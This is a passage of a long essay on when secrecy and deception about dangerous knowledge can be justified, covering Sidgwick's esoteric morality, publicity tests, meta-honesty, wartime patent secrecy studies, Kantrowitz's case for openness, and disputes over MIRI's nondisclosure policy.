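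The case about giving is the most realistic. In *Singer and the Noble Lie*, the economist Bryan Caplan notes that Singer came to recommend giving roughly 10% of income without explaining why he had lowered his standard. Caplan suspects that Singer hides what utilitarianism demands because it puts people off, and he thinks the 2010 article strongly supports this suspicion.

Singer had discussed the policy openly. In a passage from *One World* (2002), reproduced in Pomona College's *Utilitarianism as an esoteric doctrine*, he wrote that we ought to advocate a less demanding morality if doing so has better consequences. The passage gives readers a reason to ask whether 10% is what Singer really thinks people owe, which people who have heard only the figure don't have.

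### Principles that everyone could know

Immanuel Kant proposed two tests that people often confuse. An act passes one of them if the person could want everyone to act on the same principle. Sidgwick thought his exceptions could pass this test because the principle can include the condition that the person expects few others to act this way. De Lazari-Radek and Singer agree that anyone who acts in secret must accept that others may do the same in similar circumstances, including similar secrecy.

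Kant's publicity test is harder to pass. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795) he held that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its principle is incompatible with being made public. One of his examples was rebellion, because a people that openly claimed the right to overthrow its ruler would defeat its own purpose. Sidgwick used the same example to defend a divided morality. He observed that people commonly think rebellion is sometimes necessary, but also think governments should always resist it and punish the leaders if it fails, because otherwise people would rebel without good reason.

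The philosopher John Rawls made publicity a condition on all ethical principles. *Publicity in morality* (Hooker, 2010) explains the condition as a requirement that moral rules be suitable for people to acknowledge openly, teach to children and use to justify their behaviour to others. Rawls based it on the idea of a social contract, because people can't agree to live by a principle that is hidden from them.

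The condition still allows secrets, and even some lies. Tax inspectors can announce that they make surprise visits without announcing the dates. Sidgwick's voter also meets the condition, because his lie works even when everyone knows that voters may lie. The noble lie does not meet it, because citizens who knew why they were being told the myth would stop believing it.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer object that a publicity condition settles the question by definition. They think that what a society should teach is a separate question from what one person should do, and that an honest inquiry has to leave open whether someone should ever break a good public rule in secret. This objection is strong against Bernard Gert, another philosopher they criticize, because he defines morality as a public system. It is weaker against Rawls, who supports the condition because he thinks people should be able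 to agree to any principle they must live under.

### Government House

The British philosopher Bernard Williams called Sidgwick's position "Government House utilitarianism", after the official residences of colonial governors. He had in mind officials who decide among themselves what is best for their subjects and govern them without explaining why.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer concede much of this objection. They agree that colonial officials who hide their reasons can't ask their subjects to criticize those reasons, and easily persuade themselves that whatever suits the empire is best for everyone. The two philosophers also give other arguments for openness. A shared code helps people trust one another, members of an elite find it easy to justify their own privileges, schools can't teach a secret morality, and many people want others to be truthful with them. De Lazari-Radek and Singer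 therefore think that consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, should usually avoid esoteric morality.

Williams also argued that if utilitarianism required everyone to think in some other way, it would no longer deserve the name. *What's Wrong with Esoteric Morality* (Cholbi, 2020) defines a moral theory as esoteric if, supposing it is true, it gives some people sufficient reason not to believe it and rely on it. De Lazari-Radek and Singer borrow Derek Parfit's reply that a theory can be true even if people do better by not believing it. They also expect that some people should go on believing utilitarianism. This may save the theory from incoherence, but it gives a governor's subjects no way to find out whether he is mistaken.

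### Hooker and the exception for disasters

Brad Hooker defends rule consequentialism. As Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Ideal Code, Real World* summarizes it, an act is wrong if it breaks the code that would have the best expected results if nearly everyone in each new generation adopted it. Hooker therefore rejects secret exceptions to the code, even when they would do more good. But his code includes a rule to prevent disasters.

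De Lazari-Radek and Singer use that rule against him. They imagine a country whose soldiers can follow only the simplest orders, except for one genius. The soldiers must hold their positions until ordered to retreat, because if they could use their own judgment they would run at the first sign of danger. The genius correctly sees that his platoon can't win and escapes. A television crew then asks why he left. If he explains the exception truthfully, other soldiers may start using it and the country may fall to its enemies, so the rule about disasters seems to require him to lie.

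Hooker (2016), in *Wrongness, Evolutionary Debunking, Public Rules*, answers that his theory is meant for people of broadly similar intelligence. His stronger argument is that if public rules determine when people deserve blame, they also determine which acts are wrong. De Lazari-Radek and Singer accept that people should normally make decisions by public rules, and that blaming someone for following the best ones would hardly do any good. They also think that someone who rightly breaks a rule in secret and is found out should sometimes meet "a hostile public reaction". Hooker finds it implausible to separate wrongness from blame in this way.

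Kant, Rawls, Williams and Hooker reject the first step of Sidgwick's argument, that an act is right whenever no alternative has better results. De Lazari-Radek and Singer accept that step but reject their critics' premise that the principles of right and wrong must be fit for everyone to know. They think the two kinds of consequentialism would allow secret exceptions in almost the same circumstances.

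People who handle dangerous findings can choose a policy without resolving this dispute. Even if Sidgwick was right, his strongest conclusion applies only to someone who can reasonably expect perfect secrecy. A journal with a secret policy of deceiving its readers would have to teach it to every new editor, and any of them could reveal it. Sidgwick was also suspicious when a profession allowed its members to break ordinary moral rules. He thought an enlightened utilitarian would usually defend the exception openly or try to abolish it. He expected abolition to be more common, because most such exceptions serve individuals' convenience.

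### Withholding, misleading and lying

Secrecy is also easier to defend when it doesn't involve a lie. In *Secrets* (1983), Sissela Bok argued that every lie needs a justification but not every secret does. She had defined a lie in *Lying* (1978) as an intentionally deceptive message in the form of a statement, while recognizing that people also deceive through gestures, disguises and even silence.

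Suppose a patient asks a nurse what his temperature is, and it is 39.5°C. She could withhold the answer by saying that she would rather let the doctor tell him. She could mislead him by saying, truthfully, that several people on the ward have higher temperatures. Or she could lie and say it is 37°C.

Some Catholic moralists tried to distinguish misleading from lying. De Lazari-Radek and Singer take from Bok's book the example of a textbook by Charles McFadden, which suggests that a nurse may tell a patient "Your temperature is normal today" while silently adding that it is normal for someone in the patient's condition. The unspoken words don't change what the patient believes.

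Elsewhere in *Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick found that common sense doesn't clearly decide whether people must avoid causing only the false beliefs their words directly produce, or also those that listeners immediately infer. A patient whose nurse misleads him without lying may be as wrong about his temperature as one who heard a lie, although he may later notice that she never answered him. If she openly refuses to answer, he knows that he still doesn't know and can ask someone else.

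### Honesty about when one would lie

In 2018 Yudkowsky proposed a rule called "meta-honesty" for people who think that lying is sometimes right. Someone hiding refugees from the Gestapo should lie to the officers at her door, so she can't sincerely promise never to lie. But if she promises to lie only when it is justified, nobody knows what she would consider justified.

Under Yudkowsky's rule, a person should lie only where an unusually honest person would. When someone invokes the rule and asks in what kinds of situation she would lie, she must always answer truthfully. The questions have to be general, so the rule does not cover an officer who asks whether she would lie about two refugees in her attic that night, because he is trying to learn whether they are there. She can refuse to answer him, but as with any non-committal policy, she must also refuse when the attic is empty, or her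 refusal would reveal when someone is there.

Meta-honesty contradicts the last step of Sidgwick's argument. Sidgwick would have concealed both the exceptional act and the belief that justified it, whereas Yudkowsky allows someone to conceal the act but requires her to be truthful about the belief. The same approach allows an institution to keep information secret if it makes its rules for doing so public. A journal could announce that it sometimes withholds dangerous results, that it won't say which, and that it never prints a claim its editors think is false. Readers would then know how far to trust what the journal does print.

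Meta-honesty relies heavily on its requirement to be as honest as an unusually honest person, because without it a person could lie whenever it suited her, as long as she truthfully said so when asked. The rule protects only people who ask, and most readers of a scientific paper never question its author. An institution can protect those readers too by publishing its rules before anyone asks.

Meta-honesty does not allow a secret policy of hiding messages in papers, because an author who does this must admit it if someone asks whether she ever does such things. She could tell readers that her work contains secrets, as Maimonides did, but hostile readers would then know to look for them. If her plan works only while nobody suspects it, answering the question truthfully would ruin it.

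### Arguing from the effects of speaking

Meta-honesty covers what a person says about her own conduct. Jessica Taylor's *Dialogue on Appeals to Consequences* (2019) is about whether people should suppress a true claim about the world because of its effects. One character has evidence that a puppy-rescue charity saves far fewer puppies than it claims. The other replies that saying so would be bad, whether or not it is true.

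The bad effects of stating a claim can't make it false, but they might still be a reason not to state it. However, nobody can judge those effects without knowing the claim. Suppose donors give a charity $1 million because they think it saves a puppy for every $500, when the true cost is $5,000. Another charity saves one for every $1,000. If nobody tells the donors, their money saves 200 puppies. It could save 1,000 if they learned the truth and switched, so staying silent for the puppies' sake may harm them.

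A LessWrong user argued in a reply that organizations devoted to truth also have to protect other values, and gave the example of a member who kept raising veganism in discussions of other subjects. One commenter thought such conflicts rarely forced a choice between values, since the forum could give veganism its own thread and let the member link to it. This would limit where she made her argument, but anyone interested could still read it.

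Another member compared the forum to a hospital, which may value health above all else and still refuse to spend unlimited money on one child's heart transplant, because the money might save more lives if spent on equipment or on keeping staff rested. A critic answered that the hospital's decision was more like choosing which subject to study, while telling a lie in the hope that people will know more in the end is closer to chemotherapy, in which doctors poison a patient to kill a tumour. Chemotherapy can be the right treatment, but doctors need good evidence that the patient has a cancer that responds to it.

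The critic also objected to leaving things out. One member was willing never to mention that advanced AI, if it is coming, makes preventing climate change less valuable than it seems. The member thought this was correct, but feared that listeners would respond by doubting that advanced AI was coming. The critic replied that people rely on public information even when they deliberate in private, so if everyone filters what they say, everyone plans with a distorted picture. The member thought most of the harm came from treating a filtered discussion as complete, and would rather teach people that it isn't, which is also an argument for declaring what one withholds.

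### A reviewer with a dangerous result

Suppose a journal asks a biologist to review a paper about a virus. She finds the result is correct but believes publishing it would help an attacker. She could tell the editor both things and recommend withholding the paper. She could list its minor flaws, all of them real, and let the editor infer that the result is unreliable. Or she could invent a serious error.

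On Sidgwick's view, a reviewer could be right to invent an error in a dangerous paper if the lie prevented a disaster and nobody found out. But the researchers have their own data and can repeat the experiment. They can then show that the error isn't there and send the paper to another journal, whose reviewers may not notice the danger. The first editor can't warn anyone, because he thinks the paper is merely wrong. The lie therefore does little to prevent the disaster, and the reviewer risks being caught.

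A rule that let reviewers invent errors in dangerous papers would also fail the publicity test. Suppose reviewers reject 100 papers a year for serious errors, and in five of those papers the errors are invented. If the rule were public, all 100 groups of authors would have reason to doubt their reviews, including the 95 whose mistakes were real. But a journal can openly say that reviewers may recommend withholding a paper for safety, and that its editors don't always give reasons for a rejection.

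Meta-honesty leads to a similar rule. An author may ask the journal whether its reviewers ever claim to have found errors that they don't believe are there, and the journal must answer truthfully. If it answers "yes", its reviews lose much of their value, so it has a strong reason to forbid the practice. The journal doesn't have to say whether it rejected a particular paper because publishing it would be dangerous.

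The dispute over appeals to consequences is about whether a claim's effects should influence what people say about its truth. A dangerous result is no less likely to be correct, so the reviewer should report on correctness and danger separately. The editor can then weigh safety against openness, as those who defend organizations' other values would want, without being misled about the science. He can also ask biosecurity experts whether the reviewer is right about the danger, which he couldn't do if she had disguised her concern as a technical objection.

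Being fully open with the authors could still do harm if they haven't noticed how someone might misuse their result, because a reviewer who explains her concern gives them the dangerous idea. She can instead tell only the editor, who can tell the authors that the journal is holding the paper for reasons it won't discuss. They may guess that the reason is safety, but the journal won't have told them what the misuse is, and nobody will have falsely told them that their result is wrong.

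## What secrecy costs scientific research

An editor who withholds a dangerous paper, even with an honest explanation, keeps it not only from people who might misuse it but also from scientists who would have checked it or built on it.

### What openness does

Suppose a laboratory publishes a new way to measure how fast a virus mutates, together with all its data. If 100 scientists read the paper carefully and each has an independent 3% chance of noticing a particular error, the chance that at least one notices it is 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95%. If the laboratory instead shows the paper only to five experts, each three times as likely to notice the error, the chance falls to about 38%.

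Readers can use a published method in their own work. A laboratory that was about to develop the same method can save its money and study something else. Strangers can rely on the result without knowing the authors. Most will never check the data, but the authors have a reason to be careful because they know someone might.

Each form of withholding interferes with these benefits differently.

| Form of withholding | Catching errors | Reusing the work | Avoiding duplicate work | Earning strangers' trust |
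|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redaction | Only in the printed part | Only the printed part | Others know the result exists, but must redo what is missing | Readers know what they haven't seen |
| Delay | Only after the delay | Only after the delay | Lost until publication, unless the authors announce the project | Only after the delay |
| Restricted access | By approved readers | By approved readers | Kept, if there is a public summary | Outsiders have to trust the approved readers |
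| Proof without disclosure | Anyone can check the claim, but not the method | Lost | Others know the goal is reachable, but must find their own way | Strong for whatever the proof covers |
| Undeclared silence | Lost | Lost | Lost | Discovery may damage trust in the author's other work |
| Esoteric writing | Only by readers who find the hidden meaning | Only by those readers | Mostly lost | A false surface text misleads everyone else |

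Secrecy can leave scientific errors uncorrected for a long time. German physicists made a mistake about carbon that Fermi's unpublished measurement could have corrected, though in that case the uncorrected mistake helped the Allies. The claim that antitoxins didn't work against botulinum type H stood for more than a year after a journal published it.

### American inventions kept secret in wartime

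Nobody can count the discoveries that secrecy has prevented, but researchers can estimate part of the loss from what happened in the Second World War. In July 1940 Congress allowed the US Patent Office to suspend patent applications and order inventors to keep their inventions secret. Anyone who disobeyed could lose the patent and, from 1941, go to prison for up to two years. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, traced what happened to the firms and inventions involved.

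The office issued more than 11,000 orders, covering inventions as different as radar, codes and synthetic rubber. Specialists from four government agencies reviewed the applications, and the office issued an order as soon as one agency recommended it. Lifting an order early required all four agencies to agree, which could take two to six months. One official wrote that the "natural tendency" was to "play it safe". Any one agency could keep a harmless invention secret, which is the reverse of the unilateralist's curse. Almost all the orders ended together on 30 November 1945.

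Gross compared firms' patents before and after the war. For every 10-percentage-point increase in the share of a firm's wartime applications in a field that the office made secret, the firm's chance of patenting in that field in 1946–1950 fell by about 2.7 percentage points relative to the early 1930s. The drop was about 6.7 points for firms with fewer than 20 patents before the war. Across all firms, the effect was nearly as large in the late 1950s. Firms that did research for the government under wartime contracts showed no clear effect, perhaps because they still had a customer.

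These figures don't show whether the other firms invented less or stopped applying for patents and relied on trade secrets. Gross thinks they invented less, because small firms reacted more strongly even though large firms can switch to trade secrets more easily.

Secrecy also seems to have kept products off the market. Gross searched the catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont for 572 chemical terms that had first appeared in the titles of wartime patents. About 10% of the terms from ordinary patents turned up, but the 1944 and 1946 editions contained almost none of the terms from secret ones. By 1949 the two groups showed no clear difference.

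Gross tested whether secrecy kept other inventors from building on the secret inventions by counting how often later patents cited them. Officials had picked out the more important inventions, which attracted more citations anyway, so a direct comparison with other inventions would have been misleading. Gross instead relied on the timing of the secrecy orders, most of which ended on the same day. A secret application from 1940 took about two and a half years longer to become a patent than an ordinary one of the same type, while a secret application from 1945 was hardly delayed. If secrecy discourages later work, the 1940 inventions should have lost more citations.

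Among firms without government research contracts, Gross estimated that secret inventions from 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to receive a later citation than those from 1940, which had been kept secret for longer. The estimate allows for the type of technology and the year. The difference came mainly from citing patents filed three or four years after the original invention, and then it faded. Inventors apparently lost some years of follow-on work but did not lose the ideas permanently.

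Citations are an imperfect measure. The Patent Office began printing them only in 1947, and examiners rather than inventors chose most of them. They show that two inventions were related, but they don't show that one inventor had read about the other's work. Gross therefore also tracked later uses of new words from patent titles, and found a similar pattern in a small sample. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger had used new words in a similar way in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (2018), their study of the break in international science after 1914.

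The new words also suggest that the secrecy worked. Until 1945, words from the titles of secret patents were no more common in books and other patents than words from the titles of ordinary patents. Use of the words from secret patents jumped once the secrecy orders ended. This is good evidence that the public didn't learn about the inventions while they were secret, but weaker evidence that foreign governments didn't, because their spies could have learned about them before anything was published.

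The total cost to the country is unknown. The fields with the most secrecy orders grew quickly both before and after the war, so the effect on invention as a whole may have been small.

### Cheaper access to engineered mice

Other economists have studied the effects of lowering a barrier to research. The chemical company DuPont controlled patents on two techniques for engineering mice, and academics faced high costs to use the mice. The NIH negotiated easier terms for them in agreements that the American Economic Association dates to 1998 and 1999.

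*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016) compared research on the engineered mice covered by the agreements with research on other engineered mice. After the agreements, research on the covered mice grew more, which makes a general cause, such as more money for mouse genetics, a less likely explanation. The growth came largely from scientists trying a wider variety of research directions. More newcomers entered the field, and the number of new mice scientists created didn't fall, although easier access might have weakened the reward for inventing one.

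Scientists had already described these mice in published papers, so the study measures the effect of easier access, not of revealing a secret, and is most relevant to restricted access. Having to fill in forms, wait for a committee and sign a legal agreement also makes access harder, and someone new to the field may decide that an uncertain idea isn't worth the trouble.

### What carries over to secrecy for safety

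None of these studies examines scientists who kept a result secret to prevent an accident or a terrorist attack. The wartime orders protected a military advantage, DuPont was protecting its patents, and the break after 1914 came from a war between the scientists' countries.

The loss of years of follow-on work is the finding most likely to apply, because people can't build on an idea they have never heard of, no matter why it was kept secret. The firms' retreat from whole fields is less certain to apply, because a secrecy order also took away their chance to sell the invention or stop others from copying it. A university biologist doesn't usually depend on sales, but she does need publications, and she might avoid a field in which a committee could suppress years of her work.

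The harm secrecy does to research also depends on how much is withheld. During the war the Patent Office imposed secrecy on roughly one patent application in 25. Between 2005 and 2015 it received 5.8 million applications and issued 1,171 secrecy orders, or about one for every 5,000 applications. A safety policy that affected only a few papers a year would do much less damage than the wartime programme. Each withheld paper could still be a large loss, since a result that would help an attacker may also be unusually useful to everyone else.

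The studies can help estimate what science loses when a result stays secret, but they don't estimate the attacks or accidents that secrecy prevents.

### Kantrowitz's case against secrecy

In his 1989 essay *The Weapon of Openness*, the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz argued that a country that develops technology in the open will, over time, become stronger than a secretive rival, even in military terms. He accepted that secrecy makes it harder for an enemy to copy a weapon or prepare a defence, but thought the damage to the secretive country's institutions would eventually outweigh this advantage.

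Secrecy starts to damage a project when it cuts the project off from outside experts. Kantrowitz distinguished ordinary errors, which people can correct without embarrassing anyone important, from "cherished" errors, which powerful people want to protect for the sake of money or reputation. In open science, a critic can attack a cherished error at a conference or in a journal, but in a secret project she has to persuade the people whose careers depend on it, and the side with more political influence usually wins.

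Secrecy also attracts people who use it for their own advancement. In a passage that Bostrom quotes, Kantrowitz wrote that for many insiders, access to classified information is "the chief source of their power". They can hide waste and failure, and the officials who should discover these problems work under the same secrecy. A 1982 executive order forbade officials to classify information in order to conceal crimes, inefficiency or embarrassment, and Kantrowitz read this list as a summary of what secrecy makes possible.

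The Manhattan Project built the atomic bomb despite its secrecy, which Kantrowitz explained by arguing that secrecy works well for a short time in an emergency. The project's scientists had learned their habits in open laboratories, and the war gave them a strong reason to behave well. He believed the results would have been quite different if the United States had entered the war with an old, well-developed system of secrecy.

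Kantrowitz drew his most original evidence from an opponent, Admiral Bobby Inman, a former director of the National Security Agency (NSA). Inman had objected to open research on codes because it might show other countries that their codes were weak. Kantrowitz inferred that Inman believed a few mathematicians publishing openly could find techniques that large secret agencies abroad would miss. If so, they might also find techniques that the NSA had missed.

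Kantrowitz otherwise gave few concrete examples and cited even fewer sources. His argument is plausible, but it needs evidence that the harm grows with time. Suppose secrecy gives a country 10 units of benefit a year and does 2 units of harm in the first year. Secrecy is worth keeping indefinitely if the harm stays at 2 units a year. But if the harm grows by 1 unit every year, secrecy does net harm from the tenth year onwards, and by the end of the seventeenth year the net losses have cancelled the earlier gains.

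The history of secret organizations doesn't clearly support Kantrowitz's prediction that they decay. The NSA has worked in secret for decades without an obvious collapse, and it probably discovered differential cryptanalysis, an important method of analysing codes, years before outside researchers published it. However, its budget may have hidden a decline, and outsiders can't see most of its failures. Private companies also develop products in secret without decaying. Competition may protect them, because a company that wastes its money for long enough will lose customers.

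The argument against secrecy matters less for a laboratory that keeps one dangerous result secret than for an institution that makes secrecy routine. A journal that withholds a gene sequence still publishes its other papers, so critics can challenge errors the editors are attached to.

### Whether exceptions weaken the norm

Kantrowitz was concerned with what happens inside secret institutions, whereas Bostrom worries about how some people's exceptions to openness affect everyone else's habits.

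Bostrom calls this a norm hazard. Many social norms survive because people expect one another to follow them. An honest person does well in a country with little corruption but loses out to cheats in a corrupt one. True information about how others behave can therefore change people's behaviour, and may move a whole society from little corruption to widespread corruption.

A person can accept that some truths are harmful and still think that scientists should never suppress one. Bostrom suggests that perhaps the strongest reason for this uncompromising position is that norms of "truth-seeking and truthful reporting" are fragile, and convenient exceptions would put them at risk. But anyone who defends openness this way concedes that information hazards exist, because the risk to these norms comes partly from people learning that exceptions are acceptable.

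One exception to a norm of sharing data could spread. Suppose ten laboratories share all their data until one withholds a dangerous dataset. A second laboratory stops sharing when it sees one withholder, a third when it sees two, and so on until all ten have stopped. If every other laboratory tolerated at least two withholders, the first exception would change nothing. Bostrom gives no evidence about which case is closer to real science. The argument also calls for care, because people can defend almost any existing norm, good or bad, by saying that a small change will bring down the rest.

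When a laboratory withholds a dataset, the effect on other scientists depends largely on whether they think it has broken the rules. If the laboratory explains why the data are dangerous and an outside committee agrees, colleagues with harmless data have little reason to withhold theirs. If the laboratory gives no explanation, they may suspect that it is protecting its lead over them.

Hidden exceptions do the most harm when someone discovers them, because nobody knows how many others there are. Suppose scientists think it 90% likely that authors secretly leave important results out of only 1% of papers, and 10% likely that they do so in 20% of papers. On average they expect about 3% of papers to be incomplete. They then check one paper at random and find a hidden omission. The chance that such omissions are common rises from 10% to

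(0.1 × 0.2) ÷ (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 69%,

and they now expect about 14% of papers to be incomplete. A single discovery has made them much more suspicious of papers they haven't checked. If authors had declared their omissions, readers could have counted them.

Everyone can see a declared exception to publication and cite it as a precedent, which can't happen with a hidden exception that nobody discovers. Declared exceptions could therefore do more to weaken the expectation that scientists publish everything. They do much less to weaken the expectation that a paper is honest about what it contains, which science needs more than complete publication. An institution that wants to protect both expectations should keep its declared exceptions rare and let outsiders review them, so that claiming danger doesn't become an easy way to keep useful data from competitors.

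Someone who fears norm hazards might go further and praise complete openness in public while quietly making exceptions. That would be another case of Sidgwick's esoteric morality, and if people discovered it, both expectations would suffer.

### When less openness helps science

In *The Value of Openness in Open Science*, Santana argues that maximum openness can make scientific knowledge itself worse, even when nobody is in danger. Scientists have to balance openness against other values, such as accuracy and usefulness to human needs. UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on open science calls for scientific knowledge to be "as open as possible", with exceptions for national security, confidentiality and human rights, which Santana leaves aside.

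Too much communication can lead scientists to follow one another and agree too early. Suppose a small trial has a 30% chance of wrongly suggesting that a good new drug is worse than the old one. If five groups all rely on the first group's trial, there is a 30% chance that the whole field gives up on the drug. If each runs its own trial before hearing about the others, the chance that all five give up is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. Santana acknowledges that this problem arises only under particular conditions. The example supports a short delay better than lasting secrecy, since the groups still need to compare their results afterwards.

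Public scrutiny can also change what experts are willing to say. Santana describes a reviewer who advised *Nature* not to publish a study of biodiversity at local scales. The reviewer acknowledged that the authors had explained the limits of their findings, but expected journalists to ignore those limits and report that biodiversity wasn't declining. *Nature* rejected the paper, which later appeared elsewhere. The reviewer in effect treated a legitimate finding as an information hazard, and Santana thinks such decisions distort what scientists know.

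In another of Santana's cases, the ecologist Lenore Fahrig reviewed 40 years of research on the breaking up of natural habitats. The data mostly showed that fragmentation, as distinct from habitat loss, tended to increase biodiversity, but the researchers had emphasized the negative effects and played down the positive ones. Fahrig attributed this to researchers' fear that their results would be misinterpreted, which had become a bias. Santana admits that a couple of cases can't show how common this is.

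Open data and tools can also reach people who use them badly. Biologists have taken evolutionary trees that were sound for one purpose and used them for another, without understanding the limits of the methods behind them. Santana suggests that authors could sometimes share code only on request, because a colleague who emails to ask for it may also get advice on how to use it. He also imagines a public database of pollution and illness near a group of factories. The residents may lack the money or training to analyse it, while the factories' owners can hire a statistician to search it for grounds for doubt that will delay regulation.

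Common standards for sharing also have drawbacks. Requiring scientists to register their hypotheses in advance works well for experiments that test a definite prediction, but it can discourage exploratory work. Data in a uniform format are easier for computers to read, but may lose details that a specialist needs to judge whether two studies are comparable. Santana would therefore let fields and journals adopt different practices, and would prefer governments to encourage openness with incentives instead of requiring it everywhere.

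These arguments weaken the view that every restriction harms science, but they give much less support to concealment. A colleague who has to ask for code knows that the code exists, and researchers in a field that rejects a particular form of openness can say so. Santana gives examples of experts quietly adjusting their conclusions to suit an audience, and he counts this among the costs he wants to avoid.

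### Between classified and unrestricted

Governments also have to decide how many levels of openness to allow. In 1985, the US government chose two for fundamental research, meaning basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish. Under National Security Decision Directive 189, the government should either classify such research or leave it unrestricted.

The rule helps scientists tell whether they are free to discuss their work. It also discourages officials from imposing vague restrictions on research they haven't been willing to classify. But it makes no provision for a result that is too dangerous to publish in full and too useful to keep secret. Scientists can still choose to withhold material, as Wittmann and colleagues did with their protein designs, but the H5N1 groups discovered that even a voluntary agreement to limit distribution could make them lose their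 exemption from export controls.

Patent secrecy is an example of a middle category with safeguards. Under a 1951 law, a secrecy order lasts one year unless the agency that requested it renews it, and inventors can appeal. The wartime orders had no expiry date and allowed no appeal. Officials must at least decide each year whether an invention is still dangerous, although they may renew the order out of habit.

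A middle category can also expand beyond its original purpose. Gross recounts that in 2012 the Patent Office asked for public comments on using secrecy orders to protect "economic security", which would have covered inventions whose disclosure might help foreign competitors. Firms and lobbying groups objected that inventors would lose access to technical information and that companies might move their research away from the US patent system. Officials who had run the wartime programme raised similar concerns in August 1945, when they discussed whether to continue it in peacetime.

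## Secrecy in small research communities

A research group with a few dozen members rarely has safeguards like those that now apply to patent secrecy orders. Its leaders decide what to keep secret, and nobody outside the group has the power to review their decision.

The evidence about small research communities is weaker than Gross's comparison of wartime patents. It consists mostly of accounts by current and former members, along with written policies and arguments about those policies. The accounts can show that a problem arose in a group, but not how common the problem is or whether that group would have done better without secrecy.

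### Research that stayed inside the institute

Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that works on AI alignment, the problem of making artificial intelligence act according to human values. In *2018 Update* (2018), its executive director, Nate Soares, announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside MIRI unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific benefit for safety. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) called this the most extreme reaction so far to worries about publishing dangerous AI research.

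Soares feared that a theory of how to make AI safe might also help people make it more powerful. He compared two branches of mathematics. Interval arithmetic calculates an upper and a lower limit for each answer, which guards against rounding errors but doesn't make computers faster. Soares thought MIRI should publish its results widely if they were like that. Probability theory can't recognize a cat in a photograph by itself, but it helped researchers discover the methods that can. He didn't think MIRI could tell in advance which kind of result it would get, so he favoured caution and possibly very long delays before publication.

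This fear had also made it harder for MIRI's researchers to think. Some avoided pursuing an idea until they had considered whether it might be dangerous. At MIRI retreats where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside, researchers reported thinking more freely. Under the new policy, they could discuss an idea with colleagues first and worry about its dangers only if someone wanted to publish it.

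Soares's other reasons had little to do with danger. Writing papers takes time, half-formed ideas are of little use to outsiders, and people concentrate better when they don't have to justify themselves. He compared the policy to the "stealth mode" of start-ups. MIRI could have adopted it for these reasons alone, so its silence didn't show that it had found anything dangerous.

He expected the drawbacks to be "substantial". MIRI would find it harder to recruit researchers and raise money, other groups couldn't build on its work, and it would get less criticism from outside.

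Two years later, MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) reported "limited progress" on this research. Soares wrote that it had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as MIRI's main focus. MIRI's later history of its strategy describes several years of reorientation after that.

The failure doesn't show that secrecy was a mistake, since Soares had called the work "blue sky" research from the start and much speculative research fails in public too. But other researchers could learn little from the failure. The 2018 announcement gave them only general themes, such as finding more transparent foundations for AI, and the detail that MIRI wrote much of its code in the programming language Haskell. They couldn't tell which approaches to avoid, or whether the results had ever been dangerous.

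### Jessica Taylor's account

Jessica Taylor, who argued that talk of infohazards usually points to a conflict of interests, was a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (Taylor, 2021), she wrote about MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a neighbouring organization that ran workshops on reasoning. She left MIRI before Soares announced the 2018 policy, so she describes the secrecy that came before it.

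According to Taylor, many of her colleagues had secret projects, and she learned almost nothing about them. MIRI told researchers not to ask one another what they were working on, because someone with a secret project might have to admit having one. Instead, they were supposed to describe their projects to an executive, who would put people with similar projects in touch. She also says people discouraged her from publishing an estimate of when advanced AI would arrive, on the grounds that discussing the question might make it arrive sooner.

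Taylor's main complaint in *Occupational Infohazards* (2021) is that nobody could check whether the secrecy was necessary. MIRI asked employees and donors to believe that its work was extremely important but withheld the evidence, saying it was dangerous. It also withheld the information they needed to judge that danger. Taylor concluded that MIRI was in effect asking them to submit to its leaders' authority.

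People can sometimes show that they have secret knowledge without revealing it. Taylor pointed out that mathematicians in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries used secret methods to win public contests. She said that MIRI's leaders hadn't used their supposed knowledge to win bets or persuade people who disagreed with them. The comparison is somewhat unfair to MIRI, because it is easier to test a method for solving equations in a contest than to test a better understanding of AI. Soares had admitted that MIRI had to establish its progress mostly through abstract arguments, with little support from practical demonstrations.

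One conversation shows how secrecy can make a misunderstanding worse. Taylor recalled Soares telling her that the pieces needed to build artificial general intelligence, a system with broadly human-level abilities, were probably already available. He wouldn't explain because it would be dangerous, and encouraged her to work it out herself. She took this to mean that MIRI knew of a workable design. Soares later said he hadn't meant to call this likely, and hadn't expected either of them to produce a working design. If they had discussed the technical details, she could have found out how little he was claiming.

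In his reply to Taylor's first post, Soares wrote that she was truthfully reporting her experience as she remembered it, but that he felt misunderstood on several points. His examples didn't include the rule against asking colleagues about their work.

Other commenters defended the rule by pointing out that armies and intelligence agencies tell employees only what they need to know, so that one careless or disloyal person can't reveal everything. Taylor answered that MIRI could have let people say "I'm on a secret project" without saying which. This would have protected the research almost as well and let everyone else talk normally. When someone suggested that researchers might prefer a simpler rule of saying nothing, she replied that the rule wasn't voluntary. MIRI also differed from intelligence agencies in democracies, which courts and legislators can investigate. MIRI's employees had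 no comparable outside body to ask whether its secrecy was justified.

Taylor also thought the secrecy had contributed to a psychotic breakdown she suffered in October 2017. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, argued that she had left out the influence of a group of MIRI's critics, and Taylor disputed his account. Readers can't determine the cause of her breakdown from a forum debate, but her complaint about judging MIRI's research doesn't depend on that cause.

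### Rules that newcomers can't learn

People who work on biosecurity within effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good, have made a similar complaint. Senior experts disagree about what is too dangerous to discuss, and explaining why a subject is off limits may require revealing the danger, so newcomers can't easily learn the limits or dispute them. Some defer to senior people and think mainly about a few approved ideas, such as protective equipment and ultraviolet light.

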